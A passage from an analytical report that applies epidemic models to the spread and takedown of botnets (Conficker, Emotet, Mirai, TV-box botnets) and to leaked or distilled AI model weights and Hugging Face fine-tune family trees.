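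This left a large population of infected machines with nobody directing them. Sinkholes logged their connections, and *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to measure the clean-up in 62 countries. Changing internet addresses can make one machine look like several, a problem that had also inflated the counts for Code Red. German providers typically gave a subscriber a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch subscriber might keep one for months, so a weekly count of addresses would have greatly overstated Germany's infections. The study instead counted distinct addresses per hour and averaged the results. This method misses machines that are switched off, but that hardly affects the measured rate of decline.

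For each country they fitted a curve in two pieces:

before the peak: bots(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

after the peak: bots(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − t_P))

The first piece is the logistic curve Staniford used for Code Red, with growth rate r, ceiling K and midpoint t₀. The second is a decline at a constant percentage rate from the botnet's peak height H, reached at time t_P. The fits were close, with R² (the share of the variation the curve accounts for) between 0.95 and 1 in every country.

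In a typical country, the number of infected machines peaked around the last weeks of 2010, nearly two years after the working group had started to cut the operators off. The number grew for most of that time even though hardly anyone controlled the machines. Asghari and colleagues think it stopped growing because the worm had run out of unprotected machines.

The number of infected machines fell slowly. The median γ was 0.009 per week, a fall of 37% a year, so the number took about a year and a half to halve. It fell by 23% a year in countries at the slow end and by more than 50% in those at the fast end. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, and DomainTools, a company that tracks internet domains, reported more than 700,000 infected addresses still active almost seven years after the outbreak.

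The figure of 0.009 is the SIR model's removal rate minus the rate of new infections, or γ(1 − R) in the notation above. If R was 0.8 during the decline, owners were cleaning machines at five times that rate, and many of those machines were catching the worm again. Some reinfection certainly happened. Two North American internet providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were reinfected soon after cleaning up.

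Asghari and colleagues first tried the SIR model, which fitted reasonably well. They dropped it because it rules out reinfection and assumes constant rates, which is hard to believe over six years. In some countries, quite different combinations of parameters also fitted the data equally well. This matters little for forecasting, but it meant they could not use the model to compare how fast different countries cleaned up.

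The comparison between countries was meant to test whether national clean-up centres sped up the removal of infections. Germany, Japan, Australia and a few other countries had set up such centres, which collected data on infected machines, had internet providers warn the owners, and offered help with removal. Countries with centres did not clean up detectably faster than the rest (p = 0.54). The sample included so few of them that the test could easily have missed a modest effect, though a large one looks unlikely.

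The obvious excuses are weak. Most infected machines in these countries were on the networks of consumer internet providers, where the centres concentrated their efforts, and participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed the Conficker data on. The providers may have ignored the data because the botnet was already harmless. If so, they overlooked a remaining danger, since about 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious botnet, also appeared in the Conficker logs (6% when compared day by day).

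Software piracy and general technical development explained 78% of the variation between countries in peak Conficker infection, after adjusting for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Peaks were 5.5 times as high in countries with high piracy as in similar countries with low piracy, probably because people with unlicensed copies often turn off automatic updates. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, so people with infected machines were replacing them more slowly than everyone else. Asghari and colleagues find some encouragement in Finland, which has notified the owners of infected machines since 2005 and has had consistently low infection rates.

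### Emotet: removed in April, back in November

Emotet began in 2014 as malware for stealing bank details. Its operators later sold other criminals access to the computers it infected, mostly through malicious Word documents sent by email. In January 2021, police forces from eight countries took over its network of several hundred servers from the inside (Eurojust, *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*, 2021).

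The police switched off Emotet's servers and also replaced the updates that infected machines regularly downloaded with a file of their own. The file changed the encryption keys on each machine and replaced its list of servers with a list of police servers, so the operators could no longer reach the machine.

A machine received the file only if it was switched on and contacted a server that the police controlled. The FBI said that about 2,000 computers in the United States had received it by 19 February, whereas more than 45,000 American addresses had appeared to be infected in January. Some machines will have used several addresses, but the FBI also knew of thousands of infected machines that the file had not reached.

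German police set the malware to uninstall itself at 1 p.m. on 25 April, three months after the seizure, by each computer's own clock (SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*). SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* puts the number of computers at roughly one million, but it gives the same estimate for the botnet's size before the takedown, so this is probably not a count of machines cleaned. In a later operation against the Qakbot botnet, the FBI took control and removed the malware in one step. It redirected the infected machines to its own servers, which sent them a command to download an uninstaller. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that the FBI had identified more than 700,000 infected computers.

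The police file did not remove any other malware from the machine. Emotet had installed plenty, including another botnet, TrickBot. In October 2020, a group of security and telecom companies had disabled 94% of TrickBot's core servers, but Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point still counted more than 140,000 TrickBot victims over the following eleven months. In mid-November 2021, they saw machines infected with TrickBot start to install Emotet. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers who attribute Emotet's return largely to the operators of Conti, a ransomware group that had used Emotet.

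The January takedown had very likely pushed R well below 1, but this gave no protection in November. The old copies could not spread because they depended on servers that the police now held. The new copies had new servers and new encryption, so they could spread about as well as Emotet ever had. There were also as many susceptible machines as before, because Emotet got in when somebody opened an attachment, and people whose computers the police had cleaned could open another one. Immunity among the hosts would have made the epidemic hard to restart, but the takedown had only interrupted transmission, so the epidemic could restart as soon as someone brought the infection back.

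TrickBot also gave Emotet's operators many chances to reintroduce Emotet. Even if four out of five introductions die out, the probability that a hundred independent ones all die out is less than one in a billion, and TrickBot's operators controlled far more than a hundred machines.

Ladutska and colleagues put Emotet's activity from November onwards at 50% or more of its January 2021 level. *Emotet Redux* (2022), by Black Lotus Labs, a research group at the network company Lumen, shows a slower return. The operators had control servers running in November, but infected machines were scarce until mid-January. By early March the group had counted about 130,000 infected machines in total. Emotet may have been sending a lot of spam from few machines, which would reconcile the two accounts.

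A comparison with the old botnet is even rougher, because the figures come from two different observers. The official figure of 1.6 million infected computers covers every address that the police saw between April 2020 and January 2021. In 2019 Black Lotus Labs saw about 40,000 Emotet machines on an average day. Per month of observation, the new botnet added addresses at roughly a fifth of the old rate.

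Emotet's operators also paused the botnet themselves, which makes it harder to estimate the effect of the police takedown. The botnet went quiet for part of the summer of 2019. Detections dropped again in July 2022 and returned in early November (ITPro's *Hundreds of thousands of Emotet attacks spotted daily after four-month hiatus*). No epidemic model would have predicted these dates. The ten-month gap after the takedown was longer, but the operators might have been inactive for part of it anyway.

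### Mirai: what happened after the source code came out

Mirai mainly infected security cameras, video recorders and home routers. It logged in with factory-set passwords that nobody had changed. In September 2016 its operators used it to knock security journalist Brian Krebs's website offline with one of the largest floods of traffic recorded until then.

In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked Mirai for seven months. They monitored 4.7 million internet addresses for Mirai's random probes, which were easy to recognise because the malware numbered them in an unusual way. They saw probes from 55.4 million addresses. To avoid counting the same device repeatedly, they estimated the botnet's size from the number of devices scanning at the start of each hour.

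Mirai started on 1 August 2016. It had 834 devices scanning within a minute, 11,000 infected within ten minutes and 64,500 within twenty hours. The number doubled about every two and a half minutes between the first minute and the tenth, then about every eight hours for the rest of the twenty hours. Antonakakis and colleagues give an initial doubling time of 75 minutes, which is exactly the rate at which steady doubling would turn a single device into 64,500 over twenty hours.

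A likely explanation is that most of the early infections did not come from other infected devices. A single server had scanned the internet for two hours just before the outbreak, and it may have collected a list of victims for the operators to infect all at once. Those devices would belong in m, so an R estimated from the first ten minutes would be far too high.

A device infected with Mirai reported the address and password of its next victim to a central server, and a separate program run by the operators then installed the malware. Seizing that program's servers would have stopped that botnet's growth. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the device could be infected again if its password was unchanged.

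The Mirai botnet levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September 2016. On 30 September somebody published its source code on a hacking forum, and other people began to run their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues analysed 1,028 samples of the malware and traced the control servers they used. They found 33 groups of servers that shared no infrastructure with each other, which suggests many separate operators, although they could not prove that each group had a different one.

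The variants competed for the same devices. When Mirai infected a device, it shut down rival malware and closed the route it had used to enter. Some operators also attacked each other. Antonakakis and colleagues monitored 484 control servers, and 47 of them were targets of Mirai attacks.

In the simplest model of competition between botnet variants, a device can hold only one variant and becomes susceptible again once it is clean. The variant with the highest R0 then drives out all the others. Suppose one variant has an R0 of 3 and another has an R0 of 2. The first spreads until only a third of devices are susceptible, because its R is then 3 × 1/3 = 1. The second variant's R is then 2 × 1/3, or about 0.67, so it dies out.

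Mirai's largest variants were not always the ones with the most improved code. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated the botnets' relative sizes from how often customers of one large American internet provider looked up each botnet's server names. The original botnet gave way to two others in mid-October. The one with the most lookups, which attacked the internet company Dyn that month and disrupted Twitter, Netflix and other sites, showed no sign of code changes. Another botnet's operators kept adding new passwords for the malware to try, but it ranked only 19th of 33. The operators' resources and persistence may have mattered more than improvements to the software.

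The increase in operators alone did not greatly increase the number of infected devices. The large rise came in late November, when one variant began exploiting a flaw in home routers. This added a new set of susceptible hosts, many of them in Europe, and the total briefly reached 600,000. Deutsche Telekom could automatically patch its customers' affected routers, and European infections soon fell.

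By the end of February 2017 the total had fallen to about 100,000. Three networks accounted for 30% of the drop across all the networks that shrank. Telefónica Colombia's lost 38,589 infected devices, or 98.5% of its September total, and the other two lost 80% and 90%. Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that the network operators took action themselves. If so, a few companies reduced infections within five months, which years of letters to Conficker's victims had failed to do.

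Mirai is the closest botnet parallel to the forking of published AI software. After its source code was published, seizing one group's servers would have left the other 32 groups operating, and new operators could still start from the public copy. Mirai variants competed for devices because a camera could hold only one of them for long. Fine-tunes of an AI model may not compete in this way, since a hard drive can store a dozen of them without conflict.

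### TV boxes infected at the factory

Many of the large botnets of 2025 and 2026 consist of cheap Android streaming boxes. Krebs (2025), in *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?*, describes a box sold through Walmart and Best Buy for about $400. It offered thousands of channels and streaming services for a single payment, and it relayed strangers' internet traffic through the buyer's home connection. Residential proxy services sell that kind of access to customers who want to hide their location, and criminals use it to commit advertising fraud and break into accounts.

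Most of these boxes were infected directly from a source rather than by another box. A summary by Claremont Graduate University (2025) lists three ways in which the BadBox 2.0 malware reached devices: at the factory, from a server that the device contacted when first switched on, and through apps from unofficial stores. All three are source-driven spread, with β at or near zero and m accounting for all or nearly all infections. In July 2025 Google sued 25 unidentified people over the malware, according to the security company ThreatLocker.

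The largest recent takedown was of XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. On 2 November 2026, Google announced that it and its partners had dismantled the botnet, according to *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026). Google holds the manufacturer, Videostrong, responsible for building the malware into the boxes and selling access to criminals. Owners had little chance of removing the malware because it reinstalled itself from the box's built-in software at every restart, according to *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (IntelFusions, 2026). In the model, the recovery rate γ was close to zero for as long as people kept the box.

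Because the malware does not spread between boxes and is almost never removed, the number of infected boxes follows sales. Sales can spread by imitation. One brand that carried Videostrong's malware became popular after a YouTube channel with nearly 17 million subscribers featured it in 2023, according to the security startup Synthient. A graph of infections over time could therefore have looked like an epidemic, as sales graphs do for other products that fit the Bass model, even though R for the malware was zero.

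Google took legal action against the domains and servers that controlled the botnet, banned Videostrong from making certified Android devices, and closed the gap in its testing that had let the malware through. The ban should lower m if buyers don't switch to uncertified boxes. The boxes already in people's homes are cut off from the control servers but presumably still contain the malware.

Google also expects the takedown to cut criminals' access to at least 10 million other devices. The effect may be smaller, because the proxy and advertising-fraud businesses that used XCPE have other ways of distributing their software. One of these businesses was the proxy company NetNut. In July 2026, the FBI and its partners seized hundreds of domains associated with NetNut, which they accused of running a separate botnet of TV boxes called Popa. XCPE continued operating for more than three months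 after the seizure.

Kimwolf, another botnet of TV boxes, did spread from device to device. It used a weakness in the proxy services to reach other Android devices on an infected box's home network, and according to Krebs it infected millions of boxes "virtually overnight". Synthient published its findings in January 2026. Dozens of proxy companies then fixed the weakness, which lowered β without anyone having to visit people's homes. Kimwolf broke up into much smaller botnets, whose attacks network operators could manage more easily. The software remained in use, and Unit 42's *Kimwolf v7* documents a further version.

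### How much a takedown removes, and for how long

| Botnet and action | Size beforehand | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conficker: control cut from early 2009 | Still growing | Infections peaked around the end of 2010; nearly a million machines left after six years |
| TrickBot: 94% of core servers disabled, October 2020 | No comparable count | More than 140,000 victims in the next eleven months |
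| Emotet: servers seized January 2021, malware uninstalled in April | 1.6 million addresses over almost ten months | Inactive for ten months, then about 130,000 machines in total by March 2022 |
| Kimwolf: proxy companies fixed the weakness, early 2026 | Millions of boxes | Broke up into much smaller botnets |
| XCPE: servers and domains taken down, autumn 2026 | More than 1.3 million boxes | Too recent to judge |

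Takedowns often left operators able to do almost nothing at first. The number of infected machines usually fell much less, or fell later, and hardly anyone measured it with the same method before and after. Nobody can give a meaningful percentage for the drop in Emotet infections.

Conficker's was the only one of the older takedowns to keep the operators out permanently, though it removed the fewest machines from the botnet. The working group kept blocking addresses every day, and the operators eventually had little reason to return. Emotet's operators, by contrast, had customers who wanted them back and another botnet ready to install their malware. Ladutska and colleagues conclude that "taking down a botnet is easier than maintaining a botnet in de-activated state". Five or six cases are too few to separate the effect of the defenders' persistence from that of the operators' motives.

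Some designs make that maintenance harder. After acting against the Glupteba botnet, Google warned that the botnet's operators would probably try to regain control through instructions stored on the Bitcoin blockchain, where no court can have them deleted (Google's *Disrupting the Glupteba operation*). The effects of arrests don't always last either. TrickBot appeared in 2016, after the Russian authorities had arrested the people behind the earlier malware Dyre, and it shared much of Dyre's code.

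## Leaked model weights: LLaMA and other leaks

Model weights have leaked several times since 2022, and the best-known case is LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. Someone who has a model's weights can run the model on a disconnected computer, so there is no server to seize. Police could disable the Emotet botnet because every infected machine depended on its operators' servers.

### LLaMA, February to July 2023

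Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and called the release a step towards "further democratizing access" to AI research. But it gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, CyberScoop reported. One careless recipient can leak weights shared this way. If 1,000 people receive a file and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of passing it on, the chance that it leaks is 63%.

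LLaMA leaked within about a week of its release. On 3 March somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and people could soon download the model through several torrents, which are files shared over the peer-to-peer system BitTorrent. One user proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's code page on GitHub.

Some early copies did not come from 4chan. A developer known as shawwn, who published a script for downloading the weights, told The Verge on 6 March, "I downloaded it from Facebook, actually." A graph of total copies would therefore have included both downloads from Meta and copies made from other copies.

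Later that month Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice against the script, but people were already building on the weights. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which let the smaller LLaMA models run on an ordinary laptop. Far more people could then use a copy, so the number of susceptible hosts rose, much as it did for Mirai when one variant began exploiting a flaw in home routers.

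On 13 March Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a fine-tune of the smallest LLaMA model, and a group from several universities released Vicuna at the end of the month. Vicuna's developers at first published only the differences between their weights and Meta's. People needed the original LLaMA weights to use them, but by April this requirement probably stopped few people.

In June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They thought Meta's vetting had been minimal and complained that the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). Six weeks later Meta released Llama 2, a better model that most companies could download and use commercially for free, which left little reason to look for the leaked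 one.

The dates of the leak are much better documented than its size. Anyone can count the copyright notices that GitHub receives, because GitHub publishes them, and BitTorrent programs show roughly how many people are sharing a file at a given moment. But there is no reliable figure for how many people finished downloading LLaMA, how many passed it on or how many ever ran it. No single counter could have provided one, because copies came from several torrents, other mirrors and Meta itself, so any value of R for the LLaMA leak is a guess.

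### How BitTorrent spreads a file

BitTorrent cuts a file into small pieces. A new downloader contacts a server called a tracker, which returns a random list of people who are sharing the file. The downloader then fetches different pieces from several of them at once. Downloaders also upload the pieces they already have, mainly to the people who are sending them data fastest. Someone who has the whole file and stays online to share it is called a seed, and everyone sharing the file at a given time makes up the swarm.

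Qiu and Srikant (2004), in *Modeling and Performance Analysis of BitTorrent-Like Peer-to-Peer Networks*, describe a swarm with two equations. Let x be the number of downloaders and y the number of seeds:

dx/dt = λ − θx − D

dy/dt = D − γy

D = min{cx, μ(ηx + y)}

New people arrive at rate λ. Each downloader gives up at rate θ, and each seed leaves at rate γ. D is the rate at which people finish downloading, which is limited by download speed or upload capacity, whichever is scarcer. Each person can download c copies of the file per minute and upload μ. η, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of their upload capacity that downloaders can use before they have the whole file.

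Suppose first that η is zero, so that only seeds upload, and that upload capacity is the limit. The second equation becomes

dy/dt = (μ − γ)y

A seed uploads μ copies a minute for 1/γ minutes, or μ/γ copies in all. This ratio has the same form and threshold as R0 = β/γ. If seeds upload less than one full copy each, on average, before leaving, their number shrinks exponentially and the swarm dies.

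That threshold is hard to meet for large models. The biggest LLaMA model has 65 billion parameters, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second takes more than 14 hours to send one copy, and many people would close the program before then.

BitTorrent avoids this by having downloaders exchange pieces. Qiu and Srikant estimate η as 1 − (ln N/N)^k, where N is the number of pieces and k is the number of other downloaders each one is connected to. With 500 pieces and one connection, η is about 0.99. In their model, any η above zero lets the swarm reach a steady state, however quickly seeds leave.

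The reason is a matter of bookkeeping. Everyone takes one copy, so on average everyone has to supply one. If a typical seed supplies only 0.3 of a copy after finishing, downloaders must supply the other 0.7 while they are still downloading. When upload capacity is the limit and nobody gives up, the download lasts as long as that takes:

T = (1/μ − 1/γ)/η

The arrival rate λ does not appear in the formula, so a thousand times as many people could download the file without anyone waiting longer. With that much demand, a publisher's own server would slow down or cost far more to run.

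Qiu and Srikant tested the model by sharing a 530-megabyte file and studying about three days of tracker logs. At first a seed stayed for about 17 hours on average, long enough to upload 1.3 copies. Later seeds stayed for less than four hours and uploaded about 0.3 copies, but the swarm survived. The model closely matched the number of seeds, but this was not a forecast, because they had measured the arrival and departure rates from the same logs. The test was also small, with fewer than 100 people completing the download.

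Qiu and Srikant warn that a real swarm can still fail at the start if the first seeds leave too soon, because nobody will be left to download from. Their equations can't capture this failure because they assume that every piece is always available somewhere. With η above zero, the equations would even predict completed downloads in a swarm where nobody had ever had the whole file.

Swarms also die when people lose interest. *A performance study of BitTorrent-like peer-to-peer systems* found that the rate of new arrivals falls exponentially, so a file eventually becomes hard to find. Suppose 100 people join on the first day, arrivals fall by about 10% a day and everyone seeds for a day. About 1,000 people get the file, but after seven weeks there is usually no seed online. Most of them may still have the file on their disks, and any one of them could restart the swarm. The removal rate γ in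 this model is therefore the rate at which people stop sharing the file, not the rate at which they delete it.

The larger difference from SIR is that people in a swarm search for the file, whereas a worm searches for susceptible machines. Twice as many machines infected with a worm make twice as many new infections, but extra seeds add no new copies once there is enough upload capacity for everyone who wants one. If 1,000 people a week want a model, 1,000 a week will get it. That is one new copy per existing holder when 1,000 people have the model and 0.01 when 100,000 do, so R falls by a factor of 100 even though demand and the software are the same.

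Having the weights also does the holder no harm. People clean an infected computer to get rid of the malware, but people who chose to download a model have no such reason to delete it. At most, they may want the disk space back. Warnings to owners had little effect on Conficker and would presumably have even less on leaked weights.

### NovelAI, Miqu and Stable Diffusion 1.5

In October 2022, five months before the LLaMA leak, an intruder got into the code repositories of NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-written stories and AI-drawn anime pictures. The weights of its image model and some of its software then appeared as a torrent. Hobbyists soon had the model running in free software and began to blend it with other models by averaging their weights. A takedown notice against files with NovelAI's name on them would not have covered those blends.

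In late January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of the French company Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of an old model. Mistral did not have the page taken down, and Mensch left a comment there suggesting that the uploader might consider crediting the company. Mistral may have judged that a takedown would achieve little and annoy the people who liked its models.

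The third case was an open release rather than a leak. The company Runway published the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. Stability AI, which had paid for much of the model's development, asked Hugging Face to remove it and then withdrew the request. In August 2024, Runway deleted the model's Hugging Face page. The model was still widely used, and programs that downloaded it from that page stopped working. Other people had identical copies and a licence to share them, so a replacement page soon appeared on Hugging Face.

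Runway's deletion is the nearest thing to an experiment on source-driven spread, which should end when the source is removed. Stable Diffusion kept spreading after the deletion. Nearly everyone had downloaded it from a central page, and many people later downloaded it from another one, so its continued spread doesn't show that it had been passing from user to user. The dispersion k in the branching model was tiny, because a typical copy led to no further copies but a re-uploaded one could lead to a very large number.

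With transmission that uneven, the success of a withdrawal depends mostly on how many people already have the file. Suppose each holder has a one in a thousand chance of re-uploading it:

| People who have the file at withdrawal | Chance that nobody re-uploads it |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |

The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and people are probably more likely to re-upload a file once they hear that it is disappearing. Still, a publisher who notices a mistake and removes the file within an hour may well stop it from spreading, but removal after two years will not.

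### Can anyone recall released weights?

The common claim that released weights cannot be recalled is almost certainly true of any popular model, if recalling them means deleting every copy. Copies sit on private disks that no one can search, and even if every copy were gone, nobody could verify it. LLaMA and Stable Diffusion 1.5 both fit the claim, but they are weak evidence about obscure models, because nobody hears about a file that 30 people downloaded and none shared.

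Reducing use is much easier. Most people get models from a few large sites and won't look for a torrent if the page is gone. Running the largest LLaMA model in its original form also takes about 130 gigabytes of memory, more than almost any home computer has, so many users would have to rent machines from a company that could refuse them. Compressing the model from sixteen bits per parameter to four weakens this obstacle by reducing the memory needed to about 33 gigabytes.

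Obsolescence probably takes more models out of use than takedowns do, because people usually run only the best model available to them. Llama 2 gave people a reason to stop using the leaked LLaMA, which copyright notices had not done. In the swarm equations, a better model lowers λ, the rate at which new people want the old one. Obsolescence can be slow, as it was for Stable Diffusion 1.5, because hobbyists had made many add-ons that worked only with that model.

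Whether reduced use is good enough depends on the harm. Cutting use by 95% is a real success against spam or fake images, where the total volume matters. It does much less to stop one person from using a model to write a worm, because that person needs only one copy and has a strong reason to find it. Obsolescence doesn't help much either, since a model that can find exploits in 2026 can still find them in 2030. Its exploits become less useful only as owners patch the flaws, and many owners were slow to patch the flaws that Code Red and Slammer used.

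### Distillation: copying without the file

In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Washington's 2026 accusations against China concerned distillation, in which a developer sends questions to another developer's strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on the answers. No file has to leave the servers of the teacher's developer. An early example is Alpaca, which Stanford researchers trained on answers from an OpenAI model.

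*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on using US models to train Chinese ones. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They then assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Developers pay for each answer once and can then reuse it indefinitely. People can also copy the file of collected examples, which is far smaller than the weights of o1 or Qwen2.5-72B.

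AsiaOne reports that distillation can transfer selected skills but not a leading model's full capabilities, and that the developer of the student model still needs considerable computing power. A leaked file gives the recipient the same model the original developer had.

In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through over 24,000 fake accounts, according to Just Security. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so blocking any one account would have stopped very little of the collection. Defenders against the Conficker worm faced a similar problem because it generated 250 new addresses a day, but they could calculate those addresses in advance.

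On 8 September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which accuses six companies of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models. The six are the three that Anthropic had named, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The report alleges that the Chinese government probably knew, and that distillation is the core of how the companies develop AI. It also alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

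China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), and four of the companies did not immediately respond to questions. The commerce ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The ministry is right that distillation is widely used, and the US agencies themselves call it a legitimate technique. They object to fake accounts, evasion of regional blocks and breaches of terms of use.

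Independent researchers had been sceptical of the claims about Kimi K3 in July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that they saw a lack of evidence and that some credited Moonshot's own technical innovations. The September advisory is more detailed, but some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and neither American model was available until August or later. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3. They also list GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to use. These problems don't show that the main accusation is false. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that at the end of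 September OpenAI itself accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

How much distillation contributed is harder to establish than whether it happened. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. DeepSeek reported training V3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so even ten billion tokens of output from American models would be less than 0.1% of that. But a small amount of data can matter a lot late in training, when developers teach a model to reason or use tools, and most of the targeted skills the agencies listed are of that kind. The two people's account is probably closer to the truth than the official's, though nobody outside the companies can measure how much each factor contributed.

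Because there is no file to take down, the defences all act on transmission. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies detect suspicious accounts, share what they find with each other and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers would make the copy worse without alerting the distiller, but a company that misjudged an account would give a paying customer bad answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that as such methods improve, developers who rely on distillation should have little confidence in their own models. That might hold for future models, but the defences have no effect on student models that have already finished training.

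Those student models can also train other models. When DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, it also published several smaller Qwen and Llama models that it had trained on R1's answers. If R1 did learn from American models, these smaller models were already the second generation. An American company could have closed every fraudulent account the next day without affecting them, and anyone with R1's weights could still have gone on to train a third generation without querying an American server.

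## Families of fine-tuned models on Hugging Face

DeepSeek trained small Qwen and Llama models on answers from R1. Hugging Face's records have a field for the model that supplied the weights, but none for R1 as the teacher. These records are still the best available data on which AI models were derived from which others, and they allow a rough estimate of how many further models a typical fine-tune leads to.

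### How Hugging Face records parentage

Each model on Hugging Face has tags, short labels that the uploader or the training software fills in. One tag names the parent model and marks the new model as a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized version or a merge. An adapter is a small file of changes that users load on top of the parent. A quantized version stores the parent's numbers less precisely to save memory, and a merge combines the weights of several models.

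If the parent model disappears, a fine-tune normally keeps working because it contains a full set of weights, but an adapter is useless to anyone without a copy of the parent. Vicuna's first release also required a copy of its parent.

If an uploader leaves out the parent tag, the derivative looks like an original model. Different sizes of the same model usually count as unrelated, even when one company trained and released them together. Other errors arise when people process the tags. The dataset *hf derivatives monthly* breaks derivatives down by type for twenty organisations and shows zero merges for all of them, although the site hosts many merges. Spam also distorts the counts. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) ignored derivatives with five or fewer downloads and still attributed most of a June 2024 spike in Qwen derivatives to spam.

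### The shape of the family trees

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models and linked each one to its parents to form family trees. The deepest trees run to nearly 40 generations, but many are shallow and wide. They measure this with "structural virality", the average number of steps between two models in a tree. The average is just under 2 if 100 people each fine-tune the same base model, and 34 if each of them fine-tunes the previous person's model instead. Many of the trees score low, so they look more like broadcasts from one source than chains of infection.

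The ten largest families all grew along S-shaped curves. Imitation and independent choice explain such curves equally well, as Bemmaor showed for sales. The family tree is better evidence of how models spread, because it records which model each developer started from.

One of the published trees starts from Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 147 models in five generations. The base model's direct children are 5 fine-tunes and 13 quantized versions. Sixteen of these 18 have no offspring. The remaining 128 models descend from the other two, both fine-tunes, one of which has many more offspring than the other.

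Every model in a tree except the first has exactly one parent, so a tree of n models always averages (n − 1)/n offspring per model, however it grew. Dividing the 146 derivatives by the 147 models gives an average of 0.99, but this is not evidence that the models spread below the epidemic threshold.

The monkeypox method works better. The base model takes the place of the animal source, and R is the share of derivatives that came from another derivative. For Granite, R is 128/146, or 0.88.

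This estimate depends heavily on who made the two prolific fine-tunes. Developers often publish a base model together with a version further trained to follow instructions, and they tag the second as a fine-tune of the first. If one of the two is IBM's own instruction version, and 100 of the 128 later models came directly from it, then it should be treated as a second source. In that case, only 28 of the other 145 derivatives came from an outsider's derivative, and R falls to 0.19.

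### Offspring per fine-tune across the whole site

To sample pairs of relatives, Laufer and colleagues counted how often small patterns occur among all the fine-tunes on the site, and these counts can also be used to calculate R. There are 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tune and 40,922 chains of two links. Each fine-tune in this analysis has one parent, so every two-link chain ends in a different fine-tune whose parent is also a fine-tune. There are also 10,965 three-link chains, which can be used to separate the generations of fine-tunes.

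| Fine-tunes | Number | Average number of fine-tunes made from each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Made from a model with no recorded parent | 150,150 | 0.20 |
| Made from another fine-tune | 40,922 | 0.27 |
| All | 191,072 | 0.21 |

So R is about 0.21, compared with 0.88 for Granite. Laufer and colleagues probably chose the Granite tree as an illustration because it had several generations. At 0.21, each fine-tune of an original model leads to about 1.27 fine-tunes, counting itself. Most of the growth comes from people fine-tuning the original models directly.

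The number of children per fine-tune varies extremely widely around the average. The counts include 11,847,103 pairs of siblings whose shared parent is itself a fine-tune. A model with n children contributes n(n − 1)/2 such pairs, so the average of n(n − 1) over all fine-tunes is 124. In the negative binomial distribution that average equals R²(1 + 1/k), which gives a k of about 0.0004, compared with 0.2 for the very uneven example in the first section. The exact value is unreliable, because a single fine-tune with about 4,900 children would account for all of those pairs. But it is clear that nearly all fine-tunes have no children and that a few have a great many.

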